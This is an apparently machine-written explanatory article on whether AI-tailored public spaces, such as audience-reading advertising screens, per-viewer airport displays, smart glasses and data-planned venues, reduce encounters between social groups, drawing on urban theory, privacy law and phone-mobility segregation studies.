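# AI personalization of shared environments and encounters between social groups

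## The claim and the steps it depends on

AI personalization of a shared environment means that software tailors a place, or what people see in it, to an individual or to the group it assigns that individual to. A shared environment is any place or medium that people use alongside others they did not choose, such as a street, park, station, mall or restaurant. Critics argue that people who share places meet members of other ethnic, religious, economic or political groups without planning to, that these meetings build tolerance and trust, and that tailored places will have fewer of them.

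Existing products can already tailor a town square to the people who use it. Screens around the square can use cameras and AI to detect the audience in front of them and change the message to suit, a feature that Digital Signage Today's *Smart Screens That See* (2026) recommends to businesses that run displays. The events office can plan next summer's programme from data on who came to the last one. *The Civic Impact of Summer Events*, by the data company Placer.ai, reports that a segment the company calls "Near-Urban Diverse Families" made up 6.5% of visitors to Chicago's Grant Park during the Lollapalooza music festival, against 12.0% during the rest of the year. It suggests that officials could tailor future events to the segments that came, or look for ways to let more kinds of people in. Google's *How we're reimagining Maps with Gemini* explains that Ask Maps, a conversational search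 feature, personalizes its answers using information such as the places a user has searched for or saved. Two people on the same corner of the square who ask where to eat may therefore get different answers.

The combination is hypothetical, though vendors offer every part of it. The worry about it is much older than the technology.

### Where the claim comes from

Most people who make the claim owe something to the New York writer Jane Jacobs. *The Death and Life of Great American Cities* (Jacobs, 1961) argued that people on a city street come to trust one another through many small public contacts, such as nodding to the boys on the stoop, getting advice from the grocer, or hearing about a job from the hardware man. Jacobs thought these contacts were trivial individually but important together. She used "trust" to mean the half-conscious assumption that others on the street will back you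 up if you step in. She described a wide street in East Harlem with shops and stoops on one side and a housing project on the other. Adults on the older side kept the children under control. On the project side, children sprayed a fire hydrant into open windows and passing cars, and nobody dared to stop them, because nobody knew whose children they were or who would side with an adult who scolded them.

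People who borrow this argument tend to leave out that the residents on the two sides of that street had roughly the same incomes and were of the same races. The comparison is therefore about trust among neighbors and is weak evidence about trust between groups. Jacobs did think sidewalk life let people be on good terms with others very different from themselves, but she thought it worked because it required little of them. Contact on a good street is "metered by the person concerned". Her example is Bernie Jaffe, who kept a candy store around the corner from her home, held his customers' keys, lent them umbrellas and listened to their domestic troubles. When Jacobs asked whether he ever introduced his customers to each other, he was dismayed. He might mention a common interest and let them carry on from there if they wanted to.

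The idea that a democracy needs unplanned meetings comes from the legal scholar Cass Sunstein, who was writing about the early web. In *Republic.com*, Sunstein (2001) asked what happens to self-government when readers can filter out everything except what they already want. He defended newspapers and broadcasters because they supply "the unplanned and unchosen encounters" (quoted in the Nieman Reports review of the book). In an essay of the same year, *Democracy and the Internet*, he set out two requirements. People should come across material they would not have chosen in advance, even if it irritates them, and most citizens should share some experiences, since otherwise the members of a mixed society may find it hard to solve problems together or even to understand one another. Part of his reasoning rests on group polarization, the tendency of like-minded people who discuss an issue among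 themselves to end up with a more extreme version of the view they started with.

Sunstein's argument about streets draws on American constitutional law. The Supreme Court requires governments to keep streets and parks open to speakers, so a person walking to work may meet a protest they would rather have avoided. In a 2007 talk on the book's sequel, *Republic.com 2.0*, Sunstein said this made gated communities difficult. He was using the street as a model for what media ought to do. The encounters he describes are mostly with topics and opinions, although in another short essay, *Democracy and Filtering*, he adds people. He feared losing mutual understanding, which is closely related to tolerance but distinct from it.

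The sociologist Michael Schudson thought Sunstein was exaggerating. He replied in *Shaking Hands* that people have common experiences in everyday life as well as through the media, and that everyday shared experience was generally not diminishing and might even be growing. *Why cities must make room for serendipity*, a 2026 column in the Manila Bulletin, similarly presented the city as the counterweight to digital sorting, because you can't fully predict who will sit beside you on a bus. Pointing to everyday life was a decent reply when only the media were personalized, but it loses much of its force if software also sorts the people on the bus and in the square. That is roughly why the argument about AI and public space is worth having separately from the one about news feeds.

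Neither Jacobs nor Sunstein offered a theory of prejudice, but the Harvard psychologist Gordon Allport did. His 1954 contact hypothesis is that contact between members of majority and minority groups may reduce prejudice, especially under four conditions, which include equal status and common goals. Another of the four, as Hewstone (2009) summarizes them in *Living Apart, Living Together*, is that the situation should allow close relationships to develop. This fits poorly with Jacobs's view, because she valued sidewalk contact, such as a nod to the grocer, precisely because it carries no private commitments. Miles Hewstone, also a psychologist, goes further and distinguishes mere mixing from "meaningful contact", and he thinks only the latter is enough for integration.

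The recent version of the claim combines these sources. In *AI and public spaces*, an essay on the website of the European Consortium for Political Research (ECPR), Davutoğlu (2025) argues that AI is reducing public encounters. People order online when they might have walked to a shop, take an app-based ride when they might have taken the bus, and follow their phones when they might have asked a stranger for directions. Each choice makes them less likely to meet someone unlike themselves, and such contact, Davutoğlu writes, "even if brief or uncomfortable, helps build tolerance and empathy". She extends the worry to the filter bubble, the hypothesis that personalized feeds isolate users from unfamiliar people and views.

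Davutoğlu's sentence about brief contact credits the kind of meeting Jacobs described with the benefit that Allport expected from a more demanding kind. It may be true, but it needs its own evidence. Her examples also have less to do with personalization than they seem to. Someone who has groceries delivered doesn't go to the shop, whether or not the app has learned their tastes, so the errand is lost to convenience. Jacobs would consider that a real loss, because she noticed that most sidewalk contact happens on errands. Davutoğlu also worries that heavy surveillance may make minorities feel unsafe in public places, which could keep people apart even without personalization.

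### The four steps

Written out as an argument about personalization, the claim has four steps, and it needs all of them.

1. AI systems tailor shared environments to individuals or groups.
2. The tailoring reduces co-presence between groups, or it splits up attention that people in the same place would otherwise have shared.
3. As a result, members of different groups interact less.
4. The interactions that no longer happen would have improved tolerance or social trust.

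Co-presence means being in the same place at the same time, whether or not people interact. An encounter is a brief, unplanned interaction between strangers, or just a moment in which they notice each other, so two commuters asleep on the same train are co-present but have no encounter. Intergroup contact is interaction, face to face or online, between members of different social groups. It covers much more than encounters, including years of daily interaction between classmates or colleagues. An encounter between strangers from the same group, such as a chat at a bus stop, is not intergroup contact.

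Tolerance and social trust are also separate outcomes. FORRT's *Intergroup Contact Theory*, an open textbook chapter, defines prejudice as a negative attitude toward a group and its members. Tolerance here means low prejudice toward another group and a willingness to share institutions and places with it. Social trust is the belief that most people, including strangers, can be trusted. The trust Jacobs describes is narrower because it is tied to a particular street. Someone may hold nothing against any group and still think that most people would cheat a stranger.

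Any of the steps could fail while the others hold. People sorted themselves by money, friendship and neighborhood long before recommenders existed, so the fair comparison is with the places they would have gone without the software, which could be just as segregated. People in a mixed crowd may ignore each other, in which case making it less mixed would not reduce interactions. Or the lost interactions may have been unpleasant, and losing them might increase tolerance.

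The size of each effect also matters, because a modest effect at one step shrinks further at the next. Suppose, with invented numbers, that tailoring cuts a person's cross-group co-presence by a fifth and that interactions fall in proportion, from ten cross-group exchanges a month to eight. The damage to tolerance then depends on what the two lost exchanges contributed, which might be close to nothing if they were remarks about the weather and a good deal if they were conversations with a neighbor.

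### Three forms of tailoring

Critics use "personalization" for at least three things. Software can show different content to people in the same place. It can send different people to different places. Someone can also design a whole place, or an evening in it, for one group.

The audience-detecting screen is a case of different content. Two passers-by may no longer see the same advertisement. This matters for the common experience that Sunstein cared about, and perhaps for small talk, since strangers often talk about what they are both looking at. Nobody leaves the square because the advertisement changed, so any effect on co-presence would have to be indirect. For instance, people might infer from the screens that the square caters to somebody else and stop coming.

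Sending people to different places changes who is where. *Let the city make us uneasy*, an essay in Barcelona City Council's magazine, argues that micro-targeting draws people with similar data trails to the same clusters of shops, so that even falling in love at a pedestrian crossing is no longer a matter of chance. Its other example is restaurant rankings, where the places at the top get the most visits and therefore stay at the top. A ranking that is identical for everybody may leave the city's other restaurants short of customers, but it sends people from every group to the same few restaurants and could easily increase co-presence between groups. The worry about separation applies to rankings that differ from person to person in ways that track group membership.

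People can design a place for one group without software, and Jacobs gave examples from the 1950s and 60s. Chatham Village, a planned colony in Pittsburgh, worked as a close community because its residents were mostly middle-class professionals who kept apart from the lower-middle-class districts around them. This became a problem when their children reached junior high school, which other neighborhoods shared. The parents knew nobody in those neighborhoods who could work with them on the school's problems, and some families moved away. In Baltimore, residents kept benches out of a new sidewalk park on their street for fear of attracting people who did not fit in. AI adds better information about who visits a place and what draws them. Placer.ai's *Republic Square's Summer Programming* credits a free series of summer evenings in a park with bringing in visitors from farther away and from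 higher-income areas. The choice of program changed the crowd even though entry was free.

Routing people and designing places for one group directly reduce co-presence when they separate groups, but changing the content on a screen does not directly reduce it.

### Two squares

A small example shows how much mixing between groups could be lost. A town has 100 Greens, 100 Blues, and two squares that hold 100 people each. If everyone spreads out evenly, each square has 50 Greens and 50 Blues, and about half the people anyone meets belong to the other group. A recommender then detects that Greens slightly prefer the north square and Blues the south one, and it keeps acting on that preference until the north square has 80 Greens and 20 Blues and the south square has 20 Greens and 80 Blues.

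In the north square, 20% of the people a Green meets are now Blues, and 80% of the people a Blue meets are Greens. Averaged over everybody, the share of people met who belong to the other group is 0.8 × 0.2 + 0.2 × 0.8 = 32%, down from about 50%.

That average understates the drop for most people. Of the 200 residents, 160 belong to the local majority in their square, and their exposure to the other group has fallen from 50% to 20%. The other 40 now meet the other group more than they did before. Whether their extra exposure makes up for what the 160 lost depends on how attitudes respond to contact, which can't be calculated from these figures.

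More generally, if a share *p* of each square belongs to its local majority, the average is 2*p*(1 − *p*). This average changes little near even mixing. If ten people from each group change squares, producing a 60/40 split, the average drops only from 50% to 48%, although the figure for members of the local majority drops to 40%. A shift of the same size from 90/10 to complete separation lowers the average from 18% to zero. So a recommender that slightly changes where people go may have little average effect in a well-mixed town but could remove most of the remaining contact in a town that is already divided.

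How often the groups meet depends first on their sizes. If 180 Greens and 20 Blues are spread evenly across two squares, each square has 90 Greens and 10 Blues, and about 10% of the people a typical Green meets are Blue before any software is involved.

Researchers who study real cities use a related measure called experienced segregation, which is how unevenly a person's time in visited places is spread across social groups. They calculate it from movement data instead of home addresses. The toy calculation also assumes that people meet at random whoever is in the square. Real visitors arrive with friends, sit with them and look at their phones, so even when the crowd is evenly split, probably well under half of conversations cross group lines.

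## Displays, devices and places that adapt to their audience

Shops, airports and transit companies already run systems that could do the tailoring described in the argument's first step. Some pick an advertisement for whoever is nearby, some show or play something different to each person, and some help the owner of a place decide what to put in it.

### Screens that read their audience

Quividi, a French company founded in 2006, sells software that measures the audience of advertising screens. According to Quividi's *Privacy is the architecture*, a camera beside the screen films the people in front of it, and the software finds their bodies and, if the operator has enabled the option, their faces. It uses the faces to estimate each person's age and sex and to time how long they pay attention. The software holds each frame in memory for 60 to 200 milliseconds and then discards it. The company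 calls this face detection because the software registers that a face is present but does not match it to a known person, as face recognition would.

A separate program schedules what the screen shows. With an add-on, Quividi's software can send this scheduler the viewers' positions, sex and age class in less than 0.2 seconds. The operator writes rules in advance that link a type of audience to a playlist, and the scheduler changes the playlist when a rule applies. Sixteen:Nine's *Quividi Adds Software Tool To Easily Pair Specific Digital OOH Ads* describes a drag-and-drop tool that could also use mood, distance from the screen, attention, weather and traffic as triggers. The company's current list of measurements does not include mood.

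Quividi works in more than 80 countries, and its clients include 7-Eleven, the Westfield malls and the Italian station retailer Grandi Stazioni Retail, according to Intel's *Quividi Showcases Future of Audience Measurement* (2026). This covers audience measurement of all kinds, so screens in some of those countries may not change their advertisements according to who is watching. Many operators probably buy the software just to count viewers.

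Westfield is the clearest case of a company switching advertisements to suit the viewer. According to Scentre Group's *Media*, the company has more than 1,600 "SmartScreens" in 42 of the Westfield malls it owns in Australia and New Zealand. *Facial detection used by Westfield malls for targeted advertising* (O'Shea, 2023), published in the magazine of the watchdog Consumer NZ, reports that shoppers in Australian Westfields saw different advertisements for the same Samsung phone in 2019. Women aged 44 and under saw a slogan about having enough data for their "insta-habit", while older women saw "shop till you drop". Men of all ages saw an offer to stream Premier League football, next to a picture of a young man or an older one.

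Quividi, the vendor, reported that in one campaign people looked at targeted versions of the advertisement 29% longer than at untargeted ones, and that engagement rose by 82% among older men. It also reported that 73% of the audience saw a targeted advertisement.

Mixed crowds may explain some of that quarter, because the screen can show only one picture. Operators write rules to decide what a mixed crowd sees. NowSignage's *How To Set Up Quividi Content Triggers* gives "male majority" and "female majority" as examples of conditions that start a playlist. The signage company Displai suggests showing the content for women when they make up at least 50% of the people in front of the screen, so an even split is enough. In Displai's example, the screen then interrupts whatever is playing as soon as anybody pays attention for more than two seconds.

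A screen that shows whatever suits most of the people in front of it works poorly for people in a minority. If a fifth of a mall's shoppers are over 65 and people stop at the screen in random groups of five, an older shopper sees the advertisement for older people only when at least two of the other four are also over 65, which happens about 18% of the time. A younger shopper sees the advertisement for younger people about 97% of the time. Each would always see their own version if they were alone, but in a group the older shopper usually sees roughly what an ordinary poster aimed at the majority would have shown.

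Harding, in *Quividi Audience Data Conditional Play*, explains how operators can instead make an item eligible whenever the count of some category is above zero, so that one older person in a large group would be enough. The software rechecks the conditions every second. Several items can be eligible at once, so a mixed group might see an advertisement meant for each part of it in turn.

Under any of these rules, people who stand together see the same thing, but people who pass at different times or pass different screens may not. At a trade show in 2026, Quividi, Intel and Samsung showed a system that uses generative AI to adapt the advertisement itself. This could tailor advertisements much more finely than choosing among Samsung's four ready-made versions, but everyone looking at a screen would still see the same picture.

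Other installations only measure their audience. At Tsim Sha Tsui station in Hong Kong, the outdoor advertising company JCDecaux ran a pilot that estimated how many people passed, which way they walked, their age and sex, and how much they engaged with the screens. Rogerson (2026) reports in *Hong Kong station retail ads analyse audience behaviour* that the market research firm Ipsos checked the results and found an average error of about 4.5 years in the age estimates. With that error, a rule like Samsung's, which changes the slogan at 45, would regularly put people in their early forties in the wrong group. The pilot gave advertisers information about their audience, but Rogerson does not mention the screens changing what they showed.

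Almost all of these systems sort people by age and sex, but the argument about tolerance is mostly about ethnicity, religion, class and politics. Men and women of all ages already meet at home and at work, so a screen that shows them different phone advertisements is a weak example of groups losing touch. The American company Alfi built software that can detect race or ethnicity but decided not to use that capability for targeting, according to a report by the campaign group Big Brother Watch, summarized in Biometric Update's *Biometric data collection for advertising personalization comes under scrutiny*.

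### Screens that show each viewer something different

Parallel Reality, a display made by the American company Misapplied Sciences, can show each traveler only their own flight, so they don't have to search a full departures board. In *Adaptive Environments with PARALLEL REALITY™ Displays*, Dietz and Lathrop (2019) presented it as a way to avoid choosing between too many public signs, which clutter a place, and too few, which leave people without the information they need. They wrote that phones and smart glasses can adapt to the individual, but only for people who have a compatible device with them and switched on.

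An ordinary pixel, one of the dots that make up a picture, sends one color in all directions. A Parallel Reality pixel splits its light into many rays, and software sets the color and brightness of each ray separately. Suppose Ana and Ben stand three meters apart in front of the same screen. For every pixel, the software finds the ray that reaches Ana and the ray that reaches Ben. It colors Ana's rays to form the words "Gate 12" and Ben's to form "Gate 40". If a hundred people are watching, each pixel may have to send out a hundred colors at once. Misapplied Sciences told Euronews that a single pixel can project millions of rays (Chang, *New Delta airport screen shows personalised flight info to dozens of travellers*).

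The display directs light to a position, so the system has to know who is standing there. Delta Air Lines installed it at Detroit Metropolitan Airport in 2022, two years after it had first hoped to. According to Delta's *The PARALLEL REALITY™ experience*, a passenger scans a boarding pass at a kiosk and walks into the viewing area, where an overhead sensor follows them as an object without reading their face, and the picture moves with them. Passengers who leave the area have to scan again if they come back. Chang found, however, that passengers already in Delta's digital identity program could use facial recognition at the kiosk instead of a boarding pass.

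It is unclear whether the display is still running in late 2026. In March 2023, Delta told the trade journalist Daniel Brown that it was available only in Detroit (Brown, 2023, *How digital signage soars with Delta's Parallel Realities and digital transformation*). Delta had talked about stadiums and shopping centers as possible later sites.

This personalizes much more completely than a SmartScreen. Two people side by side can look at the same wall and see entirely different content. Passengers who don't opt in see generic imagery and Delta branding, so they don't get a shared board either. Some airport small talk starts when several people read about the same delay at once, and private messages would remove that opening. Losing it probably matters little for tolerance when the content is a gate number. It would matter more if the screens carried news or political messages, which nobody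 seems to have tried.

The technology also helps people who can't share in an ordinary sign because they can't read its language. At a 2020 demonstration, Perry, an editor at the engineering magazine *IEEE Spectrum*, watched it show viewers greetings with their names, in the language each had chosen.

### Glasses and headphones

Wearable devices can tailor what one person sees instead of what a shared display shows. In June 2025 the Belgian developer Stijn Spanhove demonstrated an experimental app for Spectacles, glasses made by the social media company Snap that draw images over the wearer's view. The camera films what the wearer is looking at, Google's Gemini model identifies the advertisements, and the app covers them with red blocks. The app infers nothing about the wearer, including their social group. It changes how the street looks only for the wearer, at their request, and the people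 walking beside them cannot tell.

Headphones can also personalize what people hear in a shared place. Ordinary noise cancellation lowers all sound, but in 2023 researchers at the University of Washington built a version that lets the wearer choose which kinds of sound to hear, such as sirens or birdsong, while a neural network removes the rest. A second prototype, in 2024, let the wearer look at one person for a few seconds and then hear only that person in a noisy room. Both were laboratory prototypes, but Apple and Meta sell earphones and glasses that translate speech, which could help strangers who speak different languages talk to each other.

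It isn't obvious whether these devices make encounters between social groups more or less likely. Someone who wants to ignore a crowd could already read a book, and headphones have let people shut out a train carriage since the Walkman. AI adds selectivity. People who can remove chatter but keep station announcements, or remove beggars or protesters from view but keep the traffic, have one fewer reason to take the device off. Nobody has shown an app of that kind in use, but it needs little beyond what Spanhove's already does.

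Direct evidence that smart glasses or selective headphones reduce talk between strangers is scarce, and the closest experiments are about phones. The psychologist Kostadin Kushlev and colleagues left strangers together in a waiting room, some with their smartphones and some without. Trained observers later coded their faces and found that the people with phones smiled less. In a separate experiment on finding an unfamiliar building, participants with phones had an easier time but felt less socially connected afterward, which gives some support to Davutoğlu's point about following a phone instead of asking for directions. But the phones in these studies gave people an alternative to their surroundings and did little to personalize them. Smiling less in a waiting room is also weak evidence of a change in attitude toward another group.

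### Places planned for a predicted audience

A screen or headset changes what people perceive when they are already in a place. Owners and city officials can also use data to choose a place's shops, events or facilities, which affects who goes there.

Data about audiences are easy to find. The New Zealand mall owner NZRPG uses phone location tracking "to understand foot traffic and improve centre operations", according to its *Privacy Policy* (2026). It also collects number plates in its car parks and, through its free Wi-Fi, the identifiers and approximate locations of visitors' devices. At the Westfields in Britain, which Scentre does not run, cameras track how customers move so that managers can use the space better, according to the *Privacy policy of the audience measurement system* (2025). Quividi sells a second product that models audiences by place and time from sales receipts, visitor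 counts, loyalty schemes and Wi-Fi. Outdoor advertisers combine phone location data with other sources to predict who will pass a billboard and when, without a camera there.

There is much less evidence that anyone has used AI on such data to choose a particular shop, event or park bench. The mall policies describe what the owners collect and a general purpose, such as better operations, but not any decisions based on the data. Placer.ai's report on the free summer evenings in Republic Square comes closer, because it connects a program with a change in the crowd, but the company sells such analyses and did this one after the event. Someone could do most of this work with a spreadsheet, and retailers were choosing locations by neighborhood income long before machine learning. AI may make the work cheaper and more precise, but the public evidence is not enough to determine how much it has changed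 what gets built.

Planning from visitor data is also biased, with or without AI, because the data cover only people who already come. If a mall has no prayer room or cheap place to eat, people who stay away for that reason aren't counted, and a manager who plans for the measured audience will tend to plan for the same people again. Comparing the visitors with the population of the surrounding area could show the manager who is staying away.

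### What the law protects

Courts and regulators have dealt with the camera systems mostly as a question of consent.

In 2018 ViaQuatro, the company that runs Line 4 of the São Paulo metro, installed platform doors with advertising screens and cameras. Software estimated passengers' age, sex and emotional reactions to the advertisements. The consumer group Idec sued that August, and within weeks a judge ordered the company to stop. In 2021 the court found that ViaQuatro had used passengers' images for commercial purposes without their consent and ordered it to pay 100,000 reais in collective damages, which an appeal court raised to 500,000 in 2023. Metro passengers are a clear case of people who didn't choose one another and can't easily go elsewhere.

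Canada's privacy commissioners reached a similar conclusion in 2020 about Cadillac Fairview, which had put cameras in the electronic directories of 12 malls. The company insisted that it kept no biometric data, but the investigators found that its service provider had stored facial data on five million shoppers, as O'Shea recounts, and the company stopped using the technology. The case is a good reason to check vendors' descriptions of their own systems. Quividi can point to an audit by ePrivacy, a German certification body, though Big Brother Watch complained that outsiders can't easily check the company's legal claims. IAB Canada's *OPC Takes Aim at Biometrics*, a briefing for the advertising industry on newer official guidance, still describes screens that change when they detect a likely adult audience, subject to consent and local rules.

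European data protection law is fairly lenient toward screens that keep no record of their viewers. According to guidelines summarized by the law firm Pinsent Masons, showing advertisements based on age and gender involves no biometric data if the system makes no template that could identify a person. A shop that stored templates to follow a customer from one billboard to the next would be processing biometric data.

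The EU's AI Act adds rules about categorization itself, and they apply in stages:

- Since 2 February 2025 the Act has banned systems that use biometric data to infer an individual's race, political opinions, trade union membership, religious or philosophical beliefs, sex life or sexual orientation. It also bans emotion recognition in workplaces and schools, with exceptions for medical and safety reasons.
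- From 2 August 2026 anyone who uses an emotion recognition or biometric categorization system that the law still permits has to inform the people exposed to it.
- Systems that categorize people by sensitive or protected attributes count as high-risk, which brings duties such as risk management and human oversight. These were due to apply on 2 August 2026 as well, but in November 2025 the European Commission proposed a delay, to December 2027 at the latest.

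Age and sex are not on the Act's banned list. O'Shea expected in 2023 that the Act would prohibit categorization by gender, as the proposal then did, but the final text left this out. An advertising screen in a Paris mall may therefore still sort shoppers by sex if the operator tells them and meets the other requirements, but it may not sort them by religion.

Kohere (2023), in *Privacy Commissioner considers ban on smart billboards and real-time targeted marketing*, reported that New Zealand's privacy regulator was considering a ban on marketing that targets people through their biometric information. The final rules, in the Office of the Privacy Commissioner's *Biometric Processing Privacy Code 2025* (2025), are milder. They took effect on 3 November 2025 for new systems and on 3 August 2026 for existing ones. A business may not use biometrics to infer people's mood or attention, or to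 sort them by any ground of discrimination in the Human Rights Act, which includes sex, ethnicity, religion and political opinion. The rules make exceptions for accessibility, serious threats to safety and ethically approved research.

Sorting by age is allowed, but the business must still show that the processing is necessary and that its private benefit outweighs the privacy risk "to a substantial degree". On the regulator's reading, a New Zealand SmartScreen could in principle show older and younger shoppers different Samsung advertisements but could no longer separate men from women. The Office of the Privacy Commissioner's *Rule 10* guidance lists monitoring customers' emotional reactions to store displays among the practices the code restricts. Quividi might reply that its anonymous estimates aren't personal information. In June 2026 Scentre was still selling advertisers reports of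 "real time engagement" with each SmartScreen advertisement, according to Scentre Group's *Bringing the precision of digital measurement into the physical world*. It is unclear what Scentre has done in its five New Zealand malls since August.

None of this law aims to protect a common view of a place. The New Zealand code defines five risks: breaches of data protection, misclassification, a chilling effect on people's rights, the expansion of purposes after collection, and surveillance that people can't avoid. The chilling effect is the most relevant here, since people who feel watched may stay away from a square. The bans on inferring race or religion protect privacy and guard against discrimination. As a side effect, they also block the kind of tailoring that would matter most for contact between groups, but they cover only what software infers from bodies. A company that infers religion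 from phone location data is subject to general data protection law instead of the rules on biometrics.

Comparing the systems shows the mismatch. If JCDecaux ran its Hong Kong pilot in New Zealand, estimating passengers' sex from their faces would probably break the code, even though passengers would see the same advertisements as before. Delta's display, which can show a hundred people a hundred different pictures, would have little trouble with the code if passengers used their boarding passes, because the overhead sensor doesn't read faces and everyone involved has opted in. The code also excludes most analysis that a consumer device does purely for its user's own information or entertainment. The Office of the Privacy Commissioner's *What does the Code apply to?* gives fitness trackers and virtual reality headsets as examples.

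Consent works well for privacy because each person can decide about their own data, but it works less well for things people share. If most travelers in a hall choose private messages, those who would have preferred a shared board lose it without anyone needing their consent. A lawmaker might reasonably reply that the loss is trivial, or that adverts and gate numbers were never much of a common culture. That may well be true of the systems in use now.

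### Which systems change who is there

| System | What people standing together see or hear | Effect on who is there |
|---|---|---|
| Audience-reading screens | The same thing at any one moment | None directly |
| Per-viewer screens | Different things, for those who opt in | None directly |
| Glasses and headphones | Different things, for the wearer | None directly |
| Places planned for an audience | The same thing | Direct, if the plan appeals to one group more than another |

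Parallel Reality displays and smart glasses, the most technically impressive of these systems, do not change who is present. They could split the attention of people in the same hall, but there is only indirect evidence that this reduces conversation and almost none that it affects social groups differently. Planning a place around a predicted audience can change who comes, but AI's contribution is hardest to separate here from what developers, landlords and event organizers were already doing.

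## Measuring who shares places with whom

Personalization can only separate people who would otherwise have shared a place, so the second step of the argument depends on how much different groups share places now. Researchers used to estimate this from the census, which records where people live. Phones also record where people go during the day.

The records come from ordinary apps. *7-day patterns in Black-White segregation in 49 metropolitan areas*, for example, uses data from several dozen apps, such as weather, navigation and social media apps. The apps logged a phone's position whenever it moved 100 meters or stopped for five minutes. Data companies pool such records, remove the names and sell them.

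### From phone records to a score

*Mobility patterns are associated with experienced income segregation in large US cities* (Moro, Calacci and colleagues, 2021) sets out a four-step method that several later studies use.

1. Find the phone's most common location between 10 p.m. and 6 a.m. and treat the surrounding census block group, a small area, as the owner's home.
2. Give the owner the median household income of that block group, and divide the city's phones into four equal groups, or quartiles, from the poorest areas to the richest.
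3. Count every stop of more than five minutes as a visit to the nearest venue on a list of about 1.1 million, as long as the venue is within 200 meters.
4. Work out what share of the time spent at each venue comes from each quartile. Then average these mixes for each person, weighting each venue by how long the person spent there.

The same formula turns a venue's mix or a person's exposure into a score:

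S = (2/3) × Σ|τ_q − 1/4|

Here τ_q (tau) is the share that comes from income quartile q, and Σ sums over the four quartiles. S is 0 if each quartile supplies a quarter. If one quartile supplies everything, the differences are 3/4, 1/4, 1/4 and 1/4, which add up to 3/2, so multiplying by 2/3 makes the maximum 1.

Suppose a person's exposure to the four quartiles is 50%, 25%, 15% and 10%. The differences from a quarter are 0.25, 0, 0.10 and 0.15, which add up to 0.50, so S is 0.33.

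The score ignores the person's own income, so someone from a poor area who spends the day among other poor people can score 0.33, the same as someone from that area who cleans offices for the rich. This is a weakness here because the critics worry mainly about people who meet only others like themselves.

Averaging can also hide segregation. Suppose a nurse spends 60% of her time at a clinic where the quartiles, from poorest to richest, account for 10%, 20%, 30% and 40% of visitors' time, and the other 40% at a market where the shares are 50%, 30%, 15% and 5%. The clinic scores 0.27 and the market 0.40. The nurse's exposure is 26%, 24%, 24% and 26%, which gives her a score of 0.03, though neither place is evenly mixed. Moro and colleagues found that this mostly didn't happen, since people with low scores tended to visit places with low scores (a correlation of 0.58, where 1 would be a perfect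 match).

### American cities in 2017

Moro and colleagues had six months of records, ending in March 2017, from 4.5 million phones in 11 large American metropolitan areas. After filtering, they could score 1.9 million people. The average visit was 9.5 km from the visitor's home, and only 3% of encounters were between people from the same block group. (In these studies, and in descriptions of their results here, an "encounter" usually means only that people were in the same place at the same time.) A mixed venue could be across the street from a segregated one. Museums and airports were among the more mixed places, while grocery stores and places of worship were more segregated, probably because people use the ones near home.

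People who visited many different places were less segregated than people who kept returning to a few. In a statistical model of people's segregation scores, the places they went and how they moved around accounted for 55% of the explanatory weight, and the characteristics of their home neighborhoods for the other 45%. Software could therefore affect segregation substantially if it can change people's habits.

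An app's effect on a person's score would depend on which habits it changes. A score based only on the ten places where a person spent the most time correlated at 0.97 with the full score, and people in the sample spent just 1.2% of their time in coffee shops. An app that changes where somebody drinks coffee will therefore hardly change their score, while a new workplace could change it a lot. The small effect of coffee shops is reassuring only if time is the right weight. An eight-hour shift counts 48 times as much as a ten-minute coffee, even if the person worked alone at a desk and chatted to a stranger over the coffee.

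Athey, Ferguson and colleagues (2021), in *Estimating experienced racial segregation in US cities using large-scale GPS data*, followed more than 17 million phones in 366 metropolitan areas during the first four months of 2017. They didn't know anyone's race, so they compared people whose homes were in mostly white grid cells, each about 500 feet square, with people whose homes were in mostly non-white ones. Their index is the difference between the two groups in the share of people around them who come from mostly white areas. If that share is 80% for someone from a mostly white area and 34% for someone from a mostly non-white area, the index is 0.46.

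Those two percentages are invented, but the average index of 0.46 is real. The index would have been 0.61 if people had met only their neighbors, and it was 0.21 outside people's home districts. It was about a quarter of its overall level in theaters and hotels, a little under half in restaurants and shops, and about half in parks and other outdoor spaces. Schools and churches were more segregated than the commercial places.

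Americans shared places with other racial groups more than a map of their homes would suggest, which gives some support to Schudson's reply to Sunstein that everyday life still provides common experiences. However, a cell 500 feet square can contain a row of restaurants, and the measure counts everyone in the row as exposed to everyone else. If the customers of neighboring venues differ as much by race as Moro and colleagues found they did by income, the true mixing was lower than the figures suggest.

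### Why larger cities were more segregated

*Human mobility networks reveal increased segregation in large cities* (Nilforoshan, Looi and colleagues, 2022; published in *Nature* in 2023) tested whether big cities mix people, as they might be expected to because they are crowded and diverse and many of their residents take the train. The study used data from three months of 2017, covering 1.6 billion exposures among 9.6 million people in 382 American metropolitan areas. According to the study's project page at Stanford University, an exposure happened when two phones came within 50 meters of each other within five minutes.

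The researchers measured a person's status by the estimated rent of their home, which is more precise than a neighborhood average. Their segregation score is the correlation between a person's status and the average status of the people they crossed paths with. It runs from 0 to 1 and, unlike S, accounts for the person's own status.

The ten largest metropolitan areas were 67% more segregated than those with fewer than 100,000 residents. San Francisco's segregation score was more than twice that of nearby Napa. The pattern held when the researchers controlled for other differences between cities and when they counted only people within 10 meters of each other in the same minute.

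They attribute this to the wider choice of places in large areas. A resident of one of the ten largest areas had 22 times as many full-service restaurants within 10 km of home as a resident of a small one. The typical status of a restaurant's customers also varied 63% more from one restaurant to the next in the large areas. In a town with two restaurants, doctors and warehouse workers will probably eat at the same places. A city with thousands can support restaurants that charge $10, $100 or $1,000 for a meal, each with different customers.

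This is probably the closest thing to a natural test of tailoring places to groups. Owners in big cities fit their venues to an income group, and customers choose the venues that suit them. Critics expect AI to do roughly the same thing more thoroughly. Groups shared places less where the places suited them better, which supports the second step of the critics' argument.

The largest areas offered 22 times as much choice as small ones, but their restaurants were only 29% more segregated. An app that only helps people search existing options might therefore change little, and it can't recommend a $100 restaurant in a small town that doesn't have one. It could have a larger effect by helping specialized venues find enough customers to open. The 29% difference may not be due to choice alone, because cities of different sizes also differ in ways that statistical controls can't fully capture.

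In Athey and colleagues' raw figures, major cities also tended to be more segregated. When they compared metropolitan areas with similar levels of residential segregation, however, they found less experienced segregation in denser areas with more public transport.

Specialized venues can divide even a street that looks mixed. *American cities are defined by isolated rings and pockets* (Renninger, O'Clery and Arcaute, 2024) identified four patterns of experienced segregation. The most common were rich or poor neighborhoods where visitors lacked diversity and residents met little of it elsewhere. One of the rarer patterns was a wealthy urban zone with diverse visitors whose own residents went to places full of people like themselves. Counting the people in such a district would be a misleading measure of who spends time together.

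### Which venues mix classes

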